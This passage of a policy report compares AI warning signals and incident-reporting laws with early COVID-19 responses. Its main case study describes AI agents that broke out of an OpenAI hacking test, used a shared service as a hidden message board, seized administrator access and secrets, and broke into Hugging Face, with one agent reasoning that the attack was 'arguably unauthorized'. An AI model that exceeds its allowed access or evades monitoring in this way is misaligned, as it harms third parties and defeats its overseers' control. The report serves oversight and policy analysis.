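Outside testers can close this gap if companies let them test internal models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR such access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the AI agents in use inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge. Testing timed for a model's public release would be too late to prevent that.

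### Which indicators deserve the most weight?

The table lists the indicators from longest warning to shortest. The warning times are rough, and reliability is how well each indicator shows that a dangerous ability is near or already present.

| Indicator | Who produces it, and how often | Warning time | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert forecasts | Researchers and forecasters, irregularly | Years | Low, and recently too slow |
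| Computing power and investment | Companies, in their published accounts and plans | A year or more | Low, because it doesn't show what models can do |
| Task length | METR, after some major releases | Months to over a year | Fairly good up to 16 hours, poor above |
| AI's contribution to research | Companies and METR, a few times a year | Probably under a year | Moderate, with most evidence private |
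| Dangerous-capability tests | Companies and government institutes, around releases | Weeks or none | High if positive, much lower if negative |

Indicators that give earlier warning are mostly less reliable, so different indicators suit different decisions. Rising computing power is enough reason to pay for harder tests, but not to stop a release. A positive result on a well-designed test of whether a model can help make weapons can justify stopping a release, though by then there may be little time to prepare other measures. Reports of incidents and near misses can add evidence from real use that no test provides.

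The indicators are also less independent than they look, like the alerts of 31 December 2019, nearly all of which came from the same leaked notices. Forecasters extrapolate from test scores, and METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving also depends partly on them. When tests saturate, several indicators become less informative at once. Computing power doesn't depend on test scores, so it is a useful check. If it keeps growing quickly while scores level off, testers should suspect that they have run out of hard questions before they conclude that progress has slowed.

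## Who must report AI incidents, and how fast?

Tests miss some dangers, so governments also need to know when something goes wrong with a model, even if only the company's staff are using it. California's SB 53 has required companies to report such incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. There is no equivalent federal law. Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) in June 2026. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, published by his office, said the country had "no clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong". A broader proposal, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July.

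| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who receives the report | Usual deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | $1 million |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Starts January 2027 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
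| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force | EU AI Office | 2 to 15 days | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Proposed | US Commerce Department | 7 days | $2 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Proposed | US Commerce Department | 72 hours | $1 million a day |

The three state laws apply to developers of *frontier models*, which California's SB 53 defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In California, a developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Mayer Brown, 2025).

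The European rules cover general-purpose models that pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk. The Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines: 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

Penalties differ even more than deadlines. California legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million in response to opposition, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The lower figure is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the level at which the law's stricter duties begin. Repeat violations could cost $3 million in New York, according to BillTrack50, and the same in Illinois, according to the software distributor Carahsoft. Under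 Moran's bill, each day of delay is a separate offence, so a company that reported 30 days late could owe $60 million. In Europe, a company with €10 billion in revenue could owe €300 million.

The two federal bills may change a lot before Congress votes on either. The FRONTIER Act began with sponsors from both parties (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that an earlier proposal allowed 15 days for reports instead of 72 hours. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that its original Republican co-leader, Jay Obernolte, had not formally joined the new version by 4 December.

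### Most of the state rules wait for harm

A company has to report under SB 53 only if a "critical safety incident" has occurred. The law recognises four kinds:

- somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and death or injury results
- harm results from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
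- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can occur without harm. According to the committee's analysis, legislators deliberately narrowed some of the categories to incidents "that actually result in harm". The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, had the same four categories. New York aligned some of its key definitions with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley.

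There is no public evidence that anyone was injured when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so SB 53 would probably have required a report only if the models had also deceived OpenAI in a way that revealed a greater catastrophic risk. If a thief copied a model's weights but had not yet used them to hurt anyone, the theft would not fall into the first category either, even though it would already be too late to get the copy back.

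The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses almost the same list but removes the references to death and injury. Companies would therefore have to report stolen weights or a loss of control even if no one was hurt. The July text doesn't define loss of control, so a company could still argue that a brief escape from a test environment didn't count. The European code also requires companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights, whether or not anyone is hurt.

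Moran's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), goes furthest. It would make companies report attempts by a model to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems, even if the attempts fail. Companies would also have to report some capabilities before any incident, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. These reports would give the government some of the evidence that now comes mainly from voluntary testing.

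Under the bill's provision on AI research, a company would have to report that a model can greatly accelerate AI development only if the model had shown this "when unprompted". Engineers usually ask a model to write code or run experiments, so a company could use one to double the speed of its research without having to report it. The bill also applies only to models that the Commerce Department designates, and the department would have 180 days after the bill became law to make the rules for designating them.

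The International Health Regulations require notification on less evidence. The Wuhan outbreak met their criteria on 31 December 2019, when there were 27 known patients. If the rule had required more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, China would not have had to notify anyone while its official count was 41 cases, as it was until 16 January.

New York's 72-hour deadline matches the three days that the health regulations allow for assessing an urgent report and notifying WHO. California's 15-day deadline is five times as long. A 15-day deadline starting on 31 December would have given China until 15 January, two days after Thailand confirmed its first case.

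When the deadline starts also matters. SB 53 counts from the day the company discovers the incident. A company that spends three weeks investigating whether its model deceived it might say that it discovered the incident only at the end. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) starts the 72 hours as soon as the company knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, and Illinois and both federal bills use a similar standard. This avoids the mistake some British officials made in January 2020, when they waited for proof.

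### Has anyone filed a report?

SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, so the public doesn't know how many the state has received, if any. Officials can share them with legislators and the governor, possibly after removing what companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). The first official summary is due on 1 January 2027. The state's official list of these summaries showed none filed as of August 2026 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

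New York's first summary is due in January 2028 and Illinois's in January 2029. All three states will anonymise and combine the incidents, so readers may learn how many there were but not which model was involved. An incident in Illinois in early 2027 could take two years to appear in a summary. At the growth rate METR measured, the length of tasks that models can complete would increase nearly fiftyfold in those two years.

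Secrecy is partly justified because a detailed report on how a model got past its safeguards could help a criminal do the same. But secrecy also makes it more important for officials to pass on warnings quickly. California and New York allow their agencies to share reports with other parts of government but don't require it. Moran's bill would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about each report within 30 days, or within 48 hours if there is an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm.

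If California's first summary lists no incidents, that will be weak evidence that nothing went wrong, because the definition of an incident leaves out so much. SB 53's closest equivalent to the zero reports required of clinics is a summary of the risks from a company's internal use of its models. Large developers send this summary every three months through a confidential portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries could be useful, but they contain the company's own assessment of the risk, and the law doesn't require them to include how many times a model tried to get around a control that quarter.

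### Incidents that stay inside a company

When an AI agent breaks into somebody else's computers, the victim may notice and tell the police or a journalist, but if it disables a monitor on its developer's own network, perhaps only a few employees will ever know. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders that companies "have not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". The letter gave no examples and was part of a campaign for binding rules, but its basic complaint is hard to dismiss because outsiders can't check whether the companies' disclosures are complete.

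The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor can't fill this gap, because an incident inside a company reaches them only if the company discloses it or somebody leaks it. Counts based on news reports were unreliable even for driverless car collisions, which happen on public roads.

In January 2020 Imperial College London inferred about 1,700 cases in Wuhan from three infected travellers abroad. In principle, the same reasoning can estimate how many AI incidents remain hidden:

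N = n / p

where n is the number of incidents that became public, p is the chance that any one incident becomes public, and N is the estimated total.

Suppose 20% of incidents affect someone outside the company, victims notice half of those, and half of the ones they notice become public and get traced to a model. Then p, the share of all incidents that become public and get traced, is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, and four public incidents imply 80 in total. If the three shares are instead 50%, 80% and 80%, p is 0.32 and four public incidents imply about 12.

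The Imperial team could estimate p because it knew roughly how many people flew abroad from Wuhan each day and how long infections took to detect. Nobody has comparable figures for AI. The team could also reasonably assume that an infected person was about as likely to board a plane as anyone else. The chance that an AI incident becomes public varies much more, because companies try to contain incidents and can choose which ones to disclose. We can therefore infer almost nothing from four public break-ins about how often models deceive their developers in incidents that stay inside the company.

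A rise in public incidents is just as ambiguous. New reporting laws will probably increase the count even if models become safer.

Auditors could estimate a company's detection rate by searching for incidents themselves. Suppose the company's staff find 20 incidents in a set of records. Outside auditors search the same records without seeing the staff's list and find 15, of which 10 are on both lists. The staff found two thirds of the auditors' incidents, so if they also found two thirds of all incidents, the total is about 30. The true number is probably higher, because both groups are more likely to find the obvious incidents. Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028. Under the bill's text, auditors would check whether a company follows its own published safety procedures, which must cover how it identifies incidents, but the bill doesn't require a search of this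 kind.

Reporting deadlines can't help with incidents that a company fails to notice, as Thailand's experience with disease reporting suggests. AI reporting laws may even penalise companies that monitor their models closely, since they will find more incidents to report than companies that hardly look.

Officials can also learn about hidden incidents from employees. SB 53 protects staff who warn the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if it hasn't caused any harm yet. An employee can therefore report a danger before the company has to. But the protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and legislators removed contractors from the bill. An engineer on another team who saw a model tampering with its logs would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects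 people who report violations of the law. If the event was too minor to count as a critical safety incident, there might be no violation to report.

### Should companies have to report near misses?

The Frontier Model Forum prefers voluntary channels for near misses, partly because it expects companies to share less if reporting a problem frankly can expose them to penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. It also objects to deadlines that assume a company already understands an incident's cause, because they lead to rushed and unreliable reports.

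The second objection is easier to answer. The three state laws let companies amend their reports, and Moran's bill requires follow-up reports as more information emerges, so a company can report an incident before it knows the cause. When WHO learned about the Wuhan pneumonia, it didn't know the cause either, and the warning was still useful.

The Forum's own scheme is some evidence for voluntary sharing. In March 2025 its members at the time (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. In May 2026 the Forum reported that this had led to concrete safety improvements, though it gave no examples. It was still exploring how to share information with governments. The scheme may well help the companies fix flaws, but it doesn't warn anyone else.

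Other industries combine voluntary and compulsory reporting. Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim studied nine safety-critical industries for *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). They treat how far harm has materialised and whether reporting is compulsory as separate questions, so a government could require reports of some near misses and leave others to a voluntary system.

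American aviation combines voluntary and mandatory reporting. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can send confidential reports of mistakes to a system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. Airlines must also notify accident investigators immediately of certain serious events, such as a fire in flight, even if nobody is hurt. American nuclear plants have eight hours to report a condition that could have prevented a safety system from working.

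Aviation supports the Forum's point that people report more when they don't fear punishment. It gives less support for letting companies decide whether to report, because a pilot can file a report without asking the airline. A comparable system for AI would accept confidential reports from individual engineers as well as their employers.

Moran's bill is meant to get the benefits of both. Reporting would be compulsory, but, with narrow exceptions, nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and governments could not use it to regulate the company. Governments could still use it to prevent a risk to national security or public safety, and prosecutors could rely on evidence they found independently. This seems a reasonable bargain if it produces reports that companies would otherwise withhold, but lawyers will probably argue about whether a particular use of a report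 counts as preventing a risk or regulating the company.

The bill also requires companies to report incidents that only luck kept from becoming serious, such as when a user obtained dangerous instructions but didn't want to follow them. This provision doesn't apply if the company's safeguards stopped the harm. That avoids many unimportant reports, but it could hide a useful trend. If a filter blocks 10 requests for help making a pathogen one month and 1,000 the next, the danger has grown even though the filter stopped every request.

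The Forum's worry about noise applies most strongly to the bill's rule on attempts to evade oversight. If a company's agents carry out 10 million tasks a day and try to get around a safeguard in 1 of every 100,000, the company would have to describe 100 attempts a day in detail. AI companies could instead report the rate of minor evasions each month, much as clinics report weekly totals of common diseases, and describe only serious ones individually. None of these laws or bills sets up such a system.

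Britain has not yet decided what to require. In October 2026 the government announced that it would examine how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). It plans to do this alongside its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities, and to work out the details with the operators who would have to carry out the measures. If the duty falls on those operators, a hospital might have to report a near miss with an AI agent even if the agent's developer knew nothing about it. This would provide evidence from outside the AI companies, just as Thai laboratories provided evidence from outside China when they tested travellers from Wuhan. Officials would still learn nothing about models that only the companies' own staff use.

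## What happened to the AI warnings of 2026?

Two of the year's warnings have enough dated evidence to be traced from the first signal to the response. One, about a group of AI agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July and into Hugging Face's systems, stalled inside a single company. The other was about a new model's ability to find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human, which Anthropic announced in April. That warning reached the White House within weeks, and most of the delay came afterward.

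### Six weeks of signals at OpenAI

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so the results would show the models' full ability. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but a research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage. The agents got out by exploiting flaws in a shared software service, then looked for the answers to their tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

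OpenAI's technical report gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Signal or event | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using the shared service as a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Leaders remain unaware of the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool reports suspicious activity | Staff trace it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
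| 4–5 July | The shared service fails, and responders find that somebody has taken administrator-level control of it | OpenAI opens a security incident and repairs the service |
| 7 July | None reported | OpenAI restarts the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None, because OpenAI does not know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack | The next day, OpenAI asks whether its own data are affected |
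| 19 July | A security tool reports unusual activity | OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Evidence from the two companies matches | OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |

The team's observation in late May came about six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how it had handled the early signs. Its investigation also found that on 26 May, agents in an unrelated training run had used other people's Hugging Face accounts without permission. OpenAI has no evidence connecting that incident to the July attack, but the incident was a near miss involving the same company.

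The decision of 27 June is harder to defend, though staff had some excuse. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so security tools will often report activity that looks like an attack, just as doctors in Wuhan expected to see pneumonia in December. But responders investigated the alert and found that agents were passing messages through the shared service and using it to move around the network, which the test did not call for. On-call staff still advised that nobody needed to stop the run. Stopping it would have lost some computing time and delayed a test result. The agents had gained administrator access to the service on 26 June, but responders did not discover this until 5 July.

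After the outage, OpenAI blocked the route it knew about and told the software's maker about the flaw. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet another way. OpenAI had fixed one flaw, but its agents were still inclined to look for others. Wuhan's authorities made a similar mistake on 1 January 2020, when they closed the Huanan market while the virus was already spreading between people. Stopping the run on 27 June would probably have prevented the break-in only if staff had used the time to find out why the agents were looking for flaws.

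Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) stresses that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when the decisive evidence came from outside the company. Its responders contacted Hugging Face about login credentials they had found and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

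Even on 19 July, when OpenAI did stop the tests, the agents moved faster than the responders. The alert came at 12:03 p.m. UTC, and responders began shutting the tests down at 5:37 p.m. In between, agents gained access to 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert.

Most of what outsiders know about May and June comes from OpenAI. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at the company investigating the agents' behaviour, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Thousands of agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. OpenAI had asked the researchers to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune, so they did not review decisions staff made before then. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier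 response", but used "should" instead of "could" in a summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

### The monitors that were not running

OpenAI already had monitors that might have caught the agents sooner. They flag signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. They covered many training runs and most of the staff's use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

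This is plausible because many of the agents wrote down what they were doing. One called the activity "clearly infrastructure hacking" and decided not to take part. Another reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but that it still needed the solution.

The finding benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved its monitors for the investigation to better spot the kinds of behaviour it already knew had occurred. To be useful in daily work, the monitors would also need a tolerable rate of false alarms, but OpenAI gave no figure for this.

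An extra day would have helped only if staff had used it. On 19 July they began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert, which would have been fast enough. On 27 June they had two weeks but let the run continue. OpenAI has since written rules for when responders must pause a test, which suggests it also sees the missing monitors as only part of the problem.

OpenAI later found another signal in the records of a training run for the research model. Agents had increasingly probed parts of their environment that they were not supposed to use, and training had sometimes rewarded them for it. This increase would have been a better warning than any single episode because it would have shown that the model was learning the habit. But OpenAI's investigators already knew what to look for, as did the researchers who later searched for early signs of COVID-19.

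### Other companies check their records

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own data. Anthropic found three similar incidents, according to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, and by September it had disclosed a fourth. Meta also said that its models had broken into real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

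Anthropic had the evidence in its records before anyone looked for it. Similarly, the Seattle Flu Study found the coronavirus in February 2020 within days of starting to test swabs for it. CNAS quotes an unnamed OpenAI employee who told TIME that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. One anonymous remark is weak evidence, but it fits with what the other companies found.

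### Anthropic's warning about Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). It could surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. In a few weeks it had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

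Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its Mythos model sound impressive, but outsiders could check much of what it said. Software developers had already patched the flaws Anthropic described in detail. Nguyen reports in *Scaling Intelligence* (Council on Foreign Relations) that Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser in a single evaluation.

An earlier warning had come in November 2025, when Anthropic disclosed that hackers working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to spy on about thirty targets, with the AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. Mythos showed that attackers might soon be able to do much more.

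Anthropic acted on its own warning immediately. It withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave access to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. It also committed up to $100 million in free use. The precaution was expensive, although the same partners could later become paying customers.

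### Five months of government and industry responses

Anthropic was already discussing the model with US officials when it announced the release. In May the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reached testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to NTD's *Trump Postpones Executive Order on AI*. The White House was also preparing an executive order that would let companies share new models with the government before release. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) traces the order to concern about models such as Mythos.

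President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May. Lawfare reports that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that he had spoken in the previous day or so with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and his own adviser David Sacks. An unnamed source told Axios that the order was "just something doomers wanted".

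Other objections were more specific. The draft let the government examine a model for up to 90 days before release, and some people in the industry asked whether a company could share the model with allied governments during that time. Others questioned why the Treasury would lead the work on vulnerabilities instead of the agencies that usually did it.

Trump signed a revised order, EO 14409, on 2 June, this time without a ceremony, according to Fortune (2026). *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave federal agencies 30 days to start strengthening their own defences and to set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. They had 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability and a voluntary scheme for sharing the most capable models. Under this scheme, the government may examine a model for up to 30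 days before the company gives it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order explicitly rules out requiring a licence or approval.

On 22 June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) that "the timeline is not years, it is months". On 27 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published an open letter with a similar message, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

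| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since Anthropic's warning |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May | Trump postpones the first order | 44 |
| 2 June | Trump signs EO 14409 | 56 |
| 22 June | Five Eyes statement | 76 |
| 2 July | Deadline for the first defensive measures | 86 |
| 1 August | Deadline for the test and the sharing scheme | 116 |
| 27 August | Industry's open letter | 142 |

Counting from the espionage case of November 2025 would add about five months to each figure.

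The postponement lasted only 12 days. The shorter review may matter more, since it gives officials a third as much time to study a dangerous model. Ferren's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* interprets the order as an attempt to give defenders a head start over attackers. The length of that head start depends partly on how long trusted partners have a model before its general release, and the order sets no minimum for that period. A hospital that needs two months to replace an old system could still be exposed when the model comes out.

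The order also has a gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed within weeks. Under the scheme, companies share a model before its planned release, but OpenAI never planned to release the research model that led the attack. CNAS has urged the White House to extend the order to powerful models that companies use only internally. Europe's incident-reporting rules may not cover OpenAI's research model either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

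The two public statements were more urgent than the advice they contained. The Five Eyes agencies told organisations to install security updates faster, replace unsupported systems, limit access and rehearse their response to an attack. Reuters' *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber* (2026) described this as mostly standard guidance, and the agencies themselves wrote that the actions "are not new, but are now urgent". WHO's declaration of January 2020 also came with little new advice. The advice was sound in both cases, but people who had already ignored it had little new reason to follow it.

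The open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, warned of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". The signatories asked governments to fund security for hospitals, water utilities and other essential services, and asked AI companies to provide money, training and access to models. They set no deadlines and pledged no specific sums. Some of them sell the AI tools they recommended, although those tools may well be useful.

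The US government took a more forceful step about a week before the Five Eyes statement, when it told Anthropic to block foreign access to its most advanced models (reported by Financial News, 2026, citing the Financial Times). That could keep the models away from foreign attackers, but also from foreign hospitals and software companies that want to find flaws in their own software.

### Which delays of early 2020 came back?

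The clearest parallel with Wuhan in December 2019 is that people close to the danger knew about it while decision-makers did not. One team at OpenAI saw the message board in late May and responders traced it again on 27 June, but the leaders handling the outage on 5 July did not know the board existed. Information can fail to reach the top of an organisation even when nobody suppresses it. Wuhan's police reprimanded doctors for sharing what they knew, but there is no evidence that OpenAI punished anyone.

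Anthropic published its warning about Mythos, supported it with examples that others could check, and was already talking to the government. The White House therefore had much better evidence in April 2026 than foreign governments had about COVID-19 in the first weeks of 2020.

Like many officials in early 2020, staff at OpenAI judged a real danger to be harmless. Both groups had an ordinary explanation available. OpenAI's staff could point to a hacking test, and the officials to an animal market. But OpenAI's mistake was less excusable than that of the British officials who accepted "no evidence" of spread between people, because those officials depended on information from China, while OpenAI could have read its agents' messages at any time.

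In the cyber case, the debate was more about the downsides of precautions. Trump said he postponed the order because of competition with China, a concern with no real counterpart in 2020.

Neither case had a rule set in advance for how to respond to the warning. OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide on 27 June whether unauthorised activity was serious enough to stop a test, and the company later admitted weaknesses in how it escalated early signs. In Washington, the timing and content of the order depended on what the president thought of it that week and on who had telephoned him. Britain's lack of a lockdown plan caused the same problem in 2020. Vinh Nguyen makes a related point about cybersecurity, where assumptions about how expensive attacks are went out of date because "no one was assigned to revisit them".

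Carrying out a decision was much easier for OpenAI than for governments in 2020. By 23 July it had shut down the work involving the research model and its close relatives, and on 25 July it stopped all training of the model. It also paused some training of the models it planned to release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. These steps were disruptive, but OpenAI could take them alone. It could have taken the least disruptive one, stopping a single test, on 27 June.

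The cyber warning is more like the pandemic in this respect, because thousands of organisations have to fix their own systems. EO 14409 took 56 days, while 76 days passed between Wuhan's announcement on 31 December 2019 and the US request on 16 March 2020 for people to keep apart. But the order mostly provides for preparation, so it is fairer to compare it with South Korea's meeting with test manufacturers on 27 January 2020, 27 days after the announcement.

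The harm from a delay also depends on how fast the problem is growing. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 131 days, it grows by about a third in 56 days. Infections that double every 3.5 days multiply about 65,000-fold in the same period. On that measure, Washington's delay was far less harmful than a similar one in 2020. But when an attack is under way, a response that takes even a day may come too late. OpenAI's agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to controlling several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

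### Did the system work?

There is a reasonable case that the response to the Hugging Face attack worked. Hugging Face detected the attack, replaced stolen credentials, fixed the flaws and told the public without help from OpenAI. The agents took four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data, but did no lasting damage on the scale of a major cyberattack. A Hugging Face employee who investigated the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. OpenAI then published a detailed account, and other companies reviewed their records.

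The harm was limited more by the agents' goal, which was to find test answers, than by OpenAI's control over them. They had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and held credentials for its databases and internal messages, so an attacker who wanted to cause damage could have done far more with the same access. CNAS concluded that the world had been "lucky". Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied.

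A run of harmless incidents is also weak evidence of safety. If one break-in in ten caused serious harm, there would still be about a 53% chance that six in a row caused none. OpenAI learned of its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack a week after they had finished, from evidence that the victim supplied. The attack did fairly little harm, but OpenAI would have found out no sooner if the agents had been trying to do damage.

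## At what level of evidence should a warning trigger action?

Officials who receive a warning need to judge how likely the danger is, whether a precaution is worth its drawbacks at that probability, and how long the precaution will take to put in place. Simple arithmetic helps with each judgment. The figures below are illustrative because nobody has reliable ones for most AI dangers.

### What is a signal worth?

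Suppose 1% of new AI models have a certain dangerous ability. A test flags 90% of the models that have it (its sensitivity) and 5% of those that don't (its false-alarm rate). Out of 10,000 models, 100 have the ability, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 that don't. Only 90 of the 585 flagged models, or about 15%, have the ability.

A positive result from a second test with the same error rates raises the probability to about 77%. The calculation is easiest in odds:

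new odds = old odds × (sensitivity / false-alarm rate)

The odds start at 1 to 99. Each positive result multiplies them by 90/5, or 18, so they rise to 18 to 99 after the first and 324 to 99 after the second.

This works only if the second test's errors are independent of the first's. Reports that only repeat the first result leave the probability at 15%, however many there are. Most of the online alerts of 31 December 2019 were such repeats. Similarly, two laboratories that use the same published questions may both overrate a model if its training data contained the answers.

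Even a suspicion that the second tester copied the first one's result makes two positive results much weaker evidence. A 1 in 5 chance of copying lowers the probability they imply from 77% to 41%, and a 1 in 2 chance lowers it to 25%. An official who has two warnings should therefore find out where each came from before looking for a third.

The starting probability matters too. After the same signal, an official who starts at 10% should put the danger at 67% and a colleague who starts at 0.1% should put it below 2%, and both can be reasoning correctly. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that officials consider less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. Anyone who starts from that figure needs four independent signals of this quality before judging the danger more likely than not.

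### When is a precaution worth its cost?

A precaution costs money whether or not the danger is real, but it prevents harm only if the danger is real. It is therefore worth taking when

p > C / L

where p is the probability of the harm, C is the cost of the precaution and L is the loss it would avert. Suppose the loss is $100 billion. At 15%, averting it is worth about $15 billion on average, so a precaution that costs $2 billion makes sense and one that costs $50 billion does not. A second independent signal would make the expensive one worthwhile as well.

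| Cost, as a share of the loss averted | Evidence needed | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | No signal yet | 1% |
| 2% | One signal | 15% |
| 50% | Two independent signals | 77% |
| 90% | Three independent signals | 98% |

Low-burden steps, such as Taiwan's first inspections of flights from Wuhan, need much less evidence than burdensome ones, and some low-burden steps need no warning.

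The cost should include the damage from false alarms, such as the vaccine injuries of 1976 and the mistrust that followed the 2009 pandemic. The loss averted should count only harm that the action would prevent. Suppose a company delays a model but a rival releases a similar one. If the delay then prevents only half the harm, the probability needed to justify the delay doubles.

The formula also compares only acting now with never acting, but sometimes it is better to wait. If a second test takes two weeks and nobody can use the model in the meantime, waiting for the result loses almost nothing. If the model is already in use, harm could occur during those two weeks, so the case for a temporary restriction is much stronger.

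Companies and the public can reach different answers from the same evidence. Suppose delaying a model's release would cost the company $1 billion and, if the warning is correct, avert $20 billion of harm, of which the company would bear $2 billion in lawsuits and lost business. The public benefits from the delay if the warning has more than about a 5% chance of being correct, but the company benefits only if the chance is above 50%. At 15%, a company that considered only its own profits would release the model without delay.

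Experts may not agree on the probability. For such cases, *Capability-Based Planning* proposes rating the capabilities a government would need across many imagined crises, without weighting any crisis by its likelihood. In a pilot, most methods of setting priorities gave nearly the same ranking, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. The pilot covered only 13 of 65 government capabilities, so the ranking is tentative. If the result holds up, a government could start some preparations before its experts agree on how likely each danger is.

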